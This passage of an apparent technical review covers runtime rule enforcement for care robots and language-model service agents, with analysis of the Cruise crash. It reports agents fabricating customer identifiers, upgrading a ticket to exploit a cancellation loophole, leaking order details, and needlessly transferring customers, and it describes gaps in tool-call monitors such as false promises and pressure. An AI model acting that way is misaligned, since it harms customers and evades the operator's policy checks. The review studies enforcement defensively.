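The last exception in the mealtime rule requires the robot to alert a nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). But SLEEC@run.time stops checking exceptions at the first false one, which is one of the two disputed readings of such rules, and the earlier exceptions require the patient to be asleep and in REM sleep. If a patient is awake, at risk and not ready to eat, this rule therefore triggers a reminder to eat but no alert, and the tests would also count that as correct.

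At this scale, the system was fast enough for tasks such as lunch reminders. The mean delay between a simulated change in conditions and the robot's receipt of an obligation was 76.1 milliseconds, and the longest was 104. The rule engine took 1.68 milliseconds on average. Collision avoidance still needs its own faster mechanism, because a person moving at 2 m/s covers 15 cm in 76 milliseconds. The figures also exclude the time real sensors take to recognise a condition and the time the robot takes to act.

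The enforcer ran on a separate workstation. The test robot, a TurtleBot 4, only supplied the simulated conditions and received the obligations, so its small computer does not support the developers' description of the set-up as a worst case. The paper reports a mean delay of 0.113 milliseconds for 250 further cases run on a laptop. This is probably a mistake for 0.113 seconds, because the rule engine alone took longer than 0.113 milliseconds on the workstation.

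To see how the delay grows, the developers generated 110 synthetic rule sets with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule. The rule engine's time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, reaching around 300 milliseconds at about 300 clauses. The care robot's nine rules have 23 clauses. The engine averaged 15 milliseconds on synthetic rule sets about the size of a published 39-rule set for cars. The delay would become a concern only if engineers put many more norms into one model.

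The developers ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. ARI displayed an exercise and, under other conditions, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. This showed that the enforcer can direct a real robot's speech and display. But the prototype doesn't implement time limits, so it can't enforce the one-minute rest between exercises or the five-minute limit for waking a patient. Without the five-minute limit, a robot could keep trying to wake someone who isn't responding because of severe hypoglycaemia, and never alert the nurse.

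### Simulating consequences before acting

Rules like these cover only situations that somebody foresaw. The governor that Dennis and colleagues studied instead simulates the consequences of a robot's possible actions and chooses by the predicted outcome, but it considers only the options it is given. *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) adds a planner that proposes new actions when none of the existing options would keep a person safe.

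In their example, a person may be walking towards a dangerous object. The robot simulates each place it could go and predicts how close the person would come to the danger. If every option leaves the person too close, the planner adds three points where the robot could intercept them. The robot then compares all the options in a fixed order:

1. How far does the person stay from danger?
2. How well does the robot follow a person's order?
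3. How far does the robot itself stay from danger?

A later question matters only if the options tie on the earlier ones. Distances above a threshold count as equally good, so with a threshold of 1.5 m, the robot doesn't disobey an order merely to keep someone 2 m from danger instead of 1.6 m. The ranking of the questions follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Bremner and colleagues use as a simple test case but do not recommend as a code of ethics.

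Trials of the design used two small NAO humanoids, one of which stood in for the person. When the stand-in headed for the dangerous object, the other robot moved to intercept it, and the stand-in stopped when they were half a metre apart. The simulation's travel-time estimates were wrong, so the robot arrived from the side instead of stepping into the stand-in's path. Replanning about once a second made up for the error. In another trial, the robot had been ordered to go to the dangerous object, and it intercepted the stand-in before obeying.

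The trials were an easy test of the prediction model, which assumed that people walk straight towards an object, don't know which objects are dangerous and stop near the robot. The stand-in was programmed to walk to an object and stop near the robot. It moved at 2 cm/s, half the robot's speed. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would be 80 times as fast as the stand-in. A patient who changed direction or squeezed past the robot would be a much harder test.

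Bremner and colleagues also used a model checker to prove that the robot ranks its options correctly. With two options, each property took less than a minute to check. With three, they stopped the first attempt after a week. The checker had allowed circular comparisons, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, which leave the robot with no best option, so it chooses nothing. They then ruled out such circles, using an informal argument about distances to justify this, and that reduced each check to about three days. In some trials the robot compared five options, which is more than the proof covers.

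A simulation can handle some situations without a specific rule for each. If the robot's map includes a wet floor, the same ranking covers patients walking towards it. But every value has to be expressed as a number that the robot can compare, as Bremner and colleagues acknowledge. The harm from showing a visitor someone's medical data is much harder to measure than the distance from a wet floor. A rule against sharing the data without consent is much simpler, so a care robot could reasonably use both methods.

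A third design changes the sequence of tasks. SLEEC@run.time translates each obligation into tasks that engineers have prepared, but some agents generate new plans or code while they run. Calinescu and colleagues argue that such agents have to take the rules into account when generating those plans or code. They cite norm-aware workflow adaptation, which A. L. Partis and colleagues proposed in 2025, as a step towards agents that adjust their behaviour to norms they encounter in use. For example, a robot might learn that a patient prays before lunch and move the meal reminder to after the prayer. The robot first has to recognise the preference, and engineers may not have verified the new sequence. Calinescu and colleagues list both problems as unsolved.

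### When the patient refuses

Bremner and colleagues' robot always puts safety before a person's orders. This is easier to defend if the person doesn't know about the danger, as the model assumes. If a patient understands the risk and still refuses help, preventing harm conflicts with respecting the patient's autonomy.

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) examines a hypothetical robot whose user refuses medication. Doctors, carers, patients and other stakeholders decide in advance which value should take priority, and the robot follows their rules when the conflict comes up in conversation. To organise these decisions, Townsend and colleagues use a decision ladder, a diagram that traces a choice from the first alert, through the weighing of goals, to the action. People make the value judgements at the top of the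 ladder and leave the routine steps at the bottom to the robot.

Their example leads to four responses:

| Medication refused | Robot's response |
|---|---|
| Critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler | Administer it and call support immediately |
| Critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic | Wait up to two hours, then administer it and call support |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Don't administer it, and count the refusal |
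| Not critical, refused ten times in a row | Call support and reset the count |

The formal rules don't fully match these decisions. In the text, medication of moderate urgency can wait two hours, but the formal condition is "urgency < medium", which only low urgency satisfies. The robot would therefore have to give a moderately urgent antibiotic within a minute. The rule for vitamins requires the robot to count refusals but doesn't forbid it from giving the vitamin anyway, so a robot that counted a refusal and then ignored it would comply. Stakeholders who had agreed on the table would need to check the formal rules against examples to notice either difference.

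Townsend and colleagues did not collect stakeholders' views for this case, but they propose interviews as a next step. They also caution that preventing harm should not always take priority, because the harm may be minor and the violation of autonomy serious. Their rules depend on how critical and urgent the medication is, but not on whether the patient understands the consequences of refusing it.

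The robot can settle some conflicts by asking the patient. The rehabilitation robot's rules try this with the open door. If the patient agrees, the session starts with the door open. If not, the robot closes it and alerts the nurse. Asking works well because both answers lead to an acceptable outcome and nothing urgent depends on a quick reply. SLEEC@run.time suggests extending the idea so that patients can negotiate what the robot does to meet an obligation.

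Asking a patient why she refuses critical medication is still useful, even if her answer can't decide everything. She may refuse insulin because she has already injected it. The published rule has no condition for this, so once the robot classed the insulin as critical and urgent, it would have to give her a second dose within a minute. Asking could prevent an overdose if the rules let her answer change what the robot does.

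## Enforcing service policies on language-model agents

Customer-service agents built on language models act by calling tools, which are functions that look up orders, cancel bookings or issue refunds in a company's database. The company usually puts its policy in the agent's prompt as ordinary text. Many tools don't check the policy themselves, so if the agent overlooks a rule, the tool carries out the forbidden action and returns no error.

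### A refund from policy to refusal

Researchers often study such agents with τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer from a script. The agent has tools and a written policy, and the benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows one of these scripts from policy to outcome. A customer called Mia Garcia wants to return everything in an order she paid for by credit card and have the refund sent to her PayPal account. If the agent cites company policy, she is to call this unacceptable and say she will complain. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card.

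As a formal rule, this becomes a condition that must hold before every call to the return tool:

> sameMethod(order, payment) ∨ giftCard(payment)

The software that checks the rule reads the original payment method from the order record, so nothing the customer says can change the result. In Mia's case both parts are false, and the software blocks the call. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy only in its prompt, it tried to send the refund to PayPal. With the check in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human colleague.

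The formal rule, as printed, is slightly weaker than the policy. The policy requires an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the rule only checks that the payment identifier contains "gift_card". A refund to somebody else's gift card could therefore go through unless the return tool itself checked who owned the card.

### Counting safe successes

An agent can break the policy and still leave the final database correct. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to change a delivery address but is reluctant to share personal details. The agent gains access to an account by searching for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, which the customer never mentioned, and the benchmark still awards full marks.

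Sah and colleagues therefore report a safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly and without a violation. For task i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the final database is correct and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule. Over n tasks,

> safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those 60, its success rate is 60 per cent and its safe success rate is 40 per cent.

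### Checking calls one at a time

In AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, each rule names a trigger, such as a proposed refund, and the conditions to check when it occurs. If a condition fails, AgentSpec blocks the tool call.

Two groups that built rival systems have tested AgentSpec on service tasks. Kamath and colleagues report that it raised the average conformance of open-weight models from 38 to 82 per cent. He, Desai and colleagues (2026) report more varied effects in *SOTERIA*. AgentSpec raised the share of airline tasks without a violation from 64 to 84 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, but lowered the share of violation-free tasks from 56 to 47 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming tasks.

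AgentSpec always applies its rules but still lets violations through. One likely reason is that its rules can't express everything in the specification used for scoring. Kamath and colleagues say that AgentSpec can't refer to the state that tools read and change, such as how a customer paid for an order. The competitors also wrote the AgentSpec rules for these tests, so its own developers might have done better.

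Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. Its policies permit or forbid a request based on who makes it, the action requested and the resource involved. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) presents a method for generating Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the organisation's policy documents. One language model drafts the policies. Cedar's tools then check the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply, while another language model judges whether it matches the original text. The first model revises the draft until it passes.

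A test on MedAgentBench, where agents work with electronic medical records, replayed recorded runs through the policies. In each group of runs, Cedar blocked 94 to 100 per cent of those in which the agent tried to write to a record.

This doesn't show much about whether the policies are usable. One rule required the agent to restate the patient's identity before writing, and another required confirmation. Each fired 416 times, which suggests that they stopped almost every write. The runs were recordings, so the agents couldn't respond to a block by asking for the missing confirmation. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure task success or how many legitimate writes the policies stopped.

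Cedar also evaluates each request independently, so to enforce "no refund before the customer has proved who she is", other software would have to record the identity check and pass the result to Cedar. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions to future work.

### Solving constraints while the model writes

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, handles order directly. Its rules can require, for example, that before the agent opens an order, it has found the customer's account and that account owns the order. It applies these rules while the language model is still writing the call:

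1. It parses the part of the call written so far.
2. It looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. It asks a solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold together, whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule.
4. If so, it makes the model write that part again and lowers the probability of the same violation. It repeats this until the call complies or it reaches a retry limit.

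With open-weight models, Agent-C can replace a single argument in a call. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has their models rewrite the whole call.

Replacing one argument is efficient, but the customer may not want the result. If Agent-C changed "PayPal" to "credit card" in Mia's refund, the call would obey the rule even though she had not agreed to the change. A separate rule would have to require her consent.

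Kamath and colleagues report 100 per cent conformance for every model on τ-bench. Their utility measure counts only tasks completed in compliance with the policy, so it corresponds to safe success. Utility rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, gained much more, rising from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent on the retail tasks. AgentSpec reached 37.4 per cent on the same tasks.

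### Verifying a plan before the first call

A check on a single tool call may come too late if an earlier permitted call has already left the agent with no good options. Soteria, the system described by He and colleagues, therefore makes the agent write a plan and verifies the plan before any tool runs.

The plan is a graph of steps, with conditions that decide which branch to take. For a cancellation, the agent's first plan might look up the booking, work out how old it is, cancel if it is less than a day old and refuse otherwise. The airline's policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. In Soteria's specification, this rule reads

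> ∀ cancellation c ∃ flown-check k: k ≺ c ∧ booking(k) = booking(c) ∧ result(k) = "nothing flown"

where k ≺ c means that k comes before c. An automated verifier called Dafny finds that the plan contains a path to a cancellation without such a check. Soteria returns the failed rule to the agent, which can revise its plan up to eight times.

Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck and that every tool call has valid inputs. For each step s, it works out a condition Σ(s) that covers every situation in which the agent could reach that step. If the branches leaving the step have conditions g₁ to gₙ, the plan can always continue when

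> Σ(s) → g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ ... ∨ gₙ

In the cancellation plan, the branches "at most 24 hours old" and "more than 24 hours old" cover every booking. Without the second branch, the agent would have no next step for a two-day-old booking.

Common procedures such as cancelling and refunding are stored as verified sub-plans, so the agent only has to combine them. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

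Because the agent may depart from its plan, a monitor still checks every call against the rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and the remaining steps of the plan, without the branches that no longer apply. For example, an agent that tries to cancel a booking before checking whether any of its flights have been flown is told to check first. The agent may also take harmless actions outside the plan, such as looking up a second booking for the customer, unless a stricter mode is on.

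The plan helps with required actions, which a gate cannot force. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and checks again at the end of the task.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. It had no violations, and its safe success rate averaged 46.9 per cent across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, 1.7 times the best alternative's average of 27.5 per cent. The ratios for individual combinations range from 1.2 to 7, but the highest comes from completing seven tasks out of 43 instead of one.

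Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is less certain for small models. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a limit of three revisions, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent safe success and AgentSpec 48.0, with overlapping confidence intervals. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with this model from 3.1 cents without any enforcement to 12.5 cents with Soteria.

### Zero violations of which rules

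Each claim of zero violations is relative to a particular set of rules:

| Claim | Rules used for scoring | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C: no violations on τ-bench | The benchmark's airline and retail policies, in Agent-C's language | The benchmark's designers wrote the policies, and Kamath and colleagues present the encoding |
| Soteria: no violations on three benchmarks | 98 formulas: 24 for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon | A language model drafted them, and He and colleagues checked, corrected and extended them |
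| Hand-coded guardrails: no unsafe runs on MedAgentBench | 23 of the 88 rules in a synthetic policy | Hong and colleagues wrote the policy with GPT-5.2 and coded the 23 rules by hand |

Hong and colleagues' adversarial runs with guardrails on MedAgentBench contain no violations of the 23 rules. But when Mondl and colleagues replayed the same runs against their broader Cedar policies, they found a forbidden call in 86 per cent of them.

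Whether Mia's refund can go to her PayPal account also depends on the rule set. Soteria's printed retail formulas would allow it because they permit refunds to any payment method in the customer's profile, but Agent-C's rule forbids it.

Other Soteria formulas are less strict than the policies they encode. The airline lets insured customers cancel for health or weather reasons. One of the paper's example plans checks the reason, but the formula used for scoring checks only that the customer has insurance, so an agent could cancel an insured economy ticket because the customer changed her mind. Compensation should be $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formulas accept either amount in either case.

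One loophole appears in the paper's own examples. An agent without enforcement upgraded a customer to business class, which made the booking eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit this workaround, but none of their 24 airline formulas forbids it if the agent checks for flown flights and looks up the booking again after the upgrade.

They also corrected and added formulas while auditing the results. That probably made the formulas more accurate, but it means they developed the specification partly on the tasks used to test it. A fresh set of customer requests would better test whether the formulas capture the policy.

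### When blocking helps the agent finish

Studies disagree about whether enforcement helps agents complete their tasks. Sah and colleagues report that a verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, yet safe success stayed below 5 per cent in most settings. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that simple checks increased task success, and Soteria's plans also increased it.

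| Study | Models | What checks a call | What the agent receives after a block | Result without and with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B | The agent's own model, prompted to act as a verifier | A criticism of the proposed action | Safe success: 0–2.6% without, 0–4.7% with policy rules in the verifier's prompt |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 | Four short programs that read the database | A structured reason | Correct final state: 29.6% and 42.0% for GPT-4o-mini, 61.2% and 71.6% for GPT-5.2 |
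| He and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Formulas applied to the record of calls | The reason and the remaining plan | Safe success on airline tasks: 28–52% without, 60–88% with |

The last column shows that safe success was already between 0 and 2.6 per cent without any verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rates that Sah and colleagues found. The verifier mainly added computation, with each conversation using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). They call this extra computation the "verifier tax".

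The models were also weak at the tasks themselves. Even in episodes with no blocks or tool errors, the agent reached the correct final state only 21.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent in episodes with a block but no tool error.

The 94 per cent figure covers only GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and it counts proposals, not conversations. The verifier's prompt told it to approve every search for a customer's identity, since the agent needs such searches to identify anyone, but the final audit counted a search with invented details as a violation. In retail, 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's episodes contained an invented identifier, so the verifier was approving the kind of action that most often made a successful episode unsafe.

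Sah and colleagues propose a program that checks whether each identifier came from earlier in the session, which would have stopped the search for John Doe. Such a program seems to suit the problem better than a more capable verifier, because comparing identifiers requires no judgement.

The choice of policy also matters because violating a rule doesn't always make the final database wrong. An agent that uses invented details to find an account can still make the correct address change, so blocking the search can't improve the benchmark score. But cancelling an ineligible ticket does make the database wrong, so blocking that call gives the agent a chance to succeed.

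Reddy and colleagues studied airline tasks where the tools would carry out such cancellations. For GPT-4o-mini, 78 per cent of failures left the database wrong without any tool error. Nearly all the improvement came from a check on whether a booking could be cancelled, which correctly blocked all 161 calls that it stopped. In one task, the customer lies about the circumstances to get a cancellation. Across several configurations, agents with the check succeeded at this task in all 16 attempts, while agents without it succeeded in at most one of 16.

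Programs that check calls can also be wrong. One that checked baggage allowances blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. In the retail domain, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent when checks were added, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

The gain for GPT-4o-mini is fairly solid, because a second run with new random seeds gave almost the same result. The gain for GPT-5.2 has not been replicated, and its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Both figures measure correct final states, not safe success, so they could include runs in which the agent broke a rule nobody had coded.

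For customers, consistency may matter more than the average success rate. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in all five attempts on 26 per cent of tasks with the checks, compared with 8 per cent without them.

The information an agent receives when an action is blocked probably also matters, but none of the three studies isolates its effect. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the reason returned with a block may itself help the agent recover. The agents in the verifier study also received reasons but rarely succeeded, so an explanation isn't enough for a weak model.

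Soteria's remaining plan gives the agent more help, and part of its gain comes from getting the agent to complete tasks rather than from stopping violations. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 often found the right order and product but then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. It made the expected change in only 57 per cent of the retail tasks that needed one. With a plan that specified when to make the change, it always did so, and its safe success on retail tasks rose from 46.5 to 90.4 per cent.

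Some of the remaining gap between the studies comes from their different standards. τ-bench's policy requires the agent to summarise an irreversible change and get the customer's explicit agreement to it. Sah and colleagues count a missing agreement as a violation, but Soteria's formulas don't include this requirement. They also count any search for a customer's account as authentication, whether or not the details came from the customer. The John Doe conversation could therefore be an unsafe success in one study and a safe success in the other.

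### The strength of the evidence

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for language-model agents. It rates the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme for judging how certain a body of evidence is. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

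The finding that safe success stayed low after blocking comes from a single study that nobody has replicated. Dantas and colleagues attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes. The figures without a verifier suggest a simpler explanation, that these agents almost never completed a task safely in the first place.

Their review also covers the translation of ordinary language into formal rules. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL describes the actions and goals in a planning problem, so the error rate for refund policies could be quite different. Still, a translation can be valid code but have the wrong meaning, and Cedar's checks for syntax and contradictions can't detect that. The second language model in Mondl and colleagues' process might, but it can also make mistakes.

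One person did the review's original screening, although three authors later screened a repeated search and largely agreed. The main search ended in May 2026, before Reddy and colleagues published a replicated gain on one set of airline tasks, which is useful but narrow evidence.

### What the agent says to the customer

All these systems check tool calls, but much of a service agent's work is conversation. As Mondl and colleagues note, Cedar can deny a tool call but not behaviour that consists only of dialogue. Suppose the agent tells Mia that her refund will reach her PayPal account tomorrow, and then does nothing. These systems can't block that false promise because the agent made no tool call.

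Bad advice can be just as hard to detect. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that her order is too old to return, she may give up. The database doesn't change, and a monitor that checks only tool calls finds no violation. A benchmark would record a failed task if the correct outcome was a return, but a company has no list of correct outcomes for its real customers.

An agent can even pressure a customer while making only tool calls that comply with every rule. The refund policy allows gift cards, so an agent could keep urging a customer to accept one until she stopped asking for her money back. The refund would pass the check, and the record of tool calls would be the same as if she had preferred a gift card from the start.

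Checks on tools restrict some speech, because an agent can't reveal information it couldn't retrieve. In another case from Kamath and colleagues, an agent with a different guardrail opened an order and disclosed its details to a customer who hadn't proved her identity. Agent-C prevents the disclosure by blocking the lookup. But these checks don't stop an agent that has legitimately opened an order from misstating its contents.

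Engineers can make a few important statements checkable. For example, the refund tool could send the confirmation itself, using fixed text with the actual amount and payment method, while a filter stops the agent from announcing refunds in its own words. The fixed text would be reliable, but the filter would need a judge to recognise announcements, and it could miss one phrased as "that's all sorted for you". Pressure is harder to recognise because it may build up over a dozen messages that would each be acceptable alone.

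## How guarantees fail when circumstances leave the model

A proof that an agent keeps its rules under certain assumptions doesn't establish how often those assumptions hold. Let V be the event that the agent violates its specification on a given day. Let A mean that every assumption holds that day, including the assumption that the real system behaves as the model allows. Then

> P(V) = P(V | A)·P(A) + P(V | not A)·P(not A) ≤ P(V | A) + P(not A)

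The chance of a violation is at most the chance given the assumptions plus the chance that the assumptions fail.

Suppose engineers have proved that a care robot breaks a rule with probability at most one in a million per day when their assumptions hold, but the assumptions fail on one day in a hundred. The probability that the robot breaks the rule on a given day is then at most 0.010001, the sum of the two probabilities. Improving the proof to one in a billion barely changes this bound, and even a proof that the robot never breaks the rule under the assumptions only lowers it to 0.01. Making the assumptions fail half as often lowers it to 0.005001.

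The true risk may be well below the bound. If only one assumption failure in 50 leads to a violation, the daily risk is about one in 5,000, but the proof provides no evidence for the one-in-50 figure.

A proof that assumes A provides no evidence about P(not A), the probability that A fails, so engineers have to estimate it from observation. If they see no failure in n independent days, they can be 95 per cent confident that the daily rate is below about 3/n. A trouble-free trial of 300 days therefore supports an upper bound of about 1 per cent. Supporting a bound of one in a million would take about three million days, and somebody would have to notice every failure. If a guarantee depends on ten assumptions that each fail one day in a thousand, at least one of them can fail on as many as one day in a hundred.

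The bound covers violations of the specification as written. An agent can also do harm while keeping every rule, so the bound on harm has a third term:

> P(harm) ≤ P(V | A) + P(not A) + P(harm without a violation)

### Which part was wrong

A missing rule contributes to the third term. For example, the airline agent broke none of the 24 formulas that encoded the airline's policy when it upgraded a ticket to make it eligible for cancellation and then cancelled it.

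Norms that change or differ between users have the same effect. Under the ALMI robot's rule R1, the robot must tell its user when it is time to eat. If she fasts during Ramadan, the robot would follow the rule and remind her to eat at noon every day for a month. If a shop relaxes its refund policy, an agent that still enforces the old formula will wrongly refuse refunds without any recorded violation. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* suggests that drivers in different places develop their own conventions through repeated encounters, so a merging rule that suits one city may be wrong in another.

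Misread facts belong to the second term. For example, the monitor that matched the approval string "ack" inside the word "slack" applied its rules correctly, but it treated the match as an approval when nobody had given one.

People can also act in ways the model doesn't include. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had an X-ray mode and a much weaker electron mode. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) models a similar machine. Its operator is expected to choose a mode, press Enter and then fire the beam. In one run of the model, she chooses X-ray by mistake, moves the cursor back up, chooses the electron beam and continues as usual. If she fires while the machine is still switching modes, it delivers the X-ray beam, which has roughly 100 times the current of the electron beam, without the spreader that should weaken it. Failures of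 this type caused fatal overdoses on the Therac-25.

Finally, an action can have effects that the system's designers left out of the model. After a collision, a driverless car pulled over, which should have made everyone safer, but it dragged a woman who was trapped underneath.

### The Cruise accident

That car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the accident happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and it hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports.

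The accident was a failure of a designed safe response. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone had formally proved the car safe.

The car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both set off when the light turned green. Times in the table are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The car predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating. |
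| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. The Cruise car continues at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 m) ahead of the point of impact. |
| −0.25 s | The car sends commands to brake and steer right. |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
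| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over. |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good. |

The car tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly until they collided. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the car's planner didn't account for one, although the car compared each path with its own. The car began to lose track of the pedestrian as she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof. It eventually braked because it detected an unidentified object in its way.

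Exponent calculated that the Cruise car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane, to avoid her completely. Its figures also suggest that the car could have avoided her by reacting when the Nissan hit her, because it was then about 23 m from the eventual point of impact, over three times the distance it needed to stop. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even with that earlier reaction. Koopman also argues that the Nissan hitting her should have warned the car of danger. Exponent's judgement that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more plausible, because people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

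The decision to move again followed from two errors. After a collision, the car's software inferred the point of impact from the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop.

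The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion, which made one wheel spin and the wheel-speed readings diverge. The software then entered a degraded state that triggers a stop. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. She suffered severe injuries, and at least one of her legs was under a tyre when the car came to rest.

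Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so searching for broken components would not have prevented it. The software's failure to label the woman as a pedestrian didn't affect its choice of response, because it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person. It detected a possible collision with a person, but its estimate of her location was wrong.

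The pullover was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk in that state isn't necessarily minimal. The trace of this accident satisfies the property "after a collision, the car comes to rest in the outermost lane within ten seconds", although the car would have done less harm by staying where it was.

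Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before moving. The operators connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. The city had complained about Cruise cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews, but in this case the obstruction from waiting would have been minor compared with the injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, giving as one reason that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders knew about it by the morning after the accident. In meetings with officials that day, they played, or tried to play, a video of the accident without pointing out the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The investigators found no evidence of intent to mislead. But any public estimate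 of P(not A) depends on companies reporting such events in full.

### Which mistakes a design can tolerate

Ordinary model checking establishes whether a design is safe if the user behaves as expected. Zhang and colleagues also ask how far she can depart from that behaviour before the design becomes unsafe. They define the robustness of a machine M, for an expected environment E and a property P, as the largest set of deviations under which M still satisfies P:

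> Δ(M, E, P) = behaviours of W that are not behaviours of E

W is the weakest assumption, the largest set of environment behaviours that M permits and under which P holds. To compute W, the tool combines the machine with an automaton that enters an error state when P is violated. The tool then removes every state from which the machine could reach the error by its own internal steps, because the user could not prevent the violation from there. The remaining sequences of user actions make up W.

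Suppose a care robot helps a user out of a wheelchair. She is supposed to push the brake lever, grip the robot's arm and say "ready", and the robot then lifts her. A second push releases the brake. The property is that the robot never lifts her unless the brake is on and she is gripping the arm. Design 1 lifts whenever it hears "ready". Design 2 first checks sensors on the brake and the arm, and ignores "ready" if either check fails. Both ignore "ready" once a lift has begun.

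| What the user does | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake, grip, ready (as expected) | Safe lift | Safe lift |
| Grip, ready (skips the brake) | Lifts with the brake off | Doesn't lift |
| Brake, ready (skips the grip) | Lifts without a grip | Doesn't lift |
| Brake, brake, grip, ready | Lifts with the brake off | Doesn't lift |
| Brake, grip, grip, ready | Safe lift | Safe lift |
| Brake, grip, ready, ready | Safe lift | Safe lift |

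Both designs pass a check that uses only the expected behaviour, but Design 1 tolerates two of the five deviations and Design 2 tolerates all five. Each deviation that a design tolerates removes one way for the assumptions to fail. Suppose users skip the brake in 1 per cent of lifts, skip the grip in 0.3 per cent, push the lever twice in 0.2 per cent and do something that neither design tolerates in 0.1 per cent. The second term of the bound is then 1.6 per cent for Design 1 and 0.1 per cent for Design 2, as long as the new sensors work.

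A user who never says "ready" does not count as deviating, because "brake, grip" is the start of a normal run. Nothing unsafe happens, but she stays in her chair. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only safety properties. To cover liveness, it would also have to consider environments that fail to do what the machine needs.

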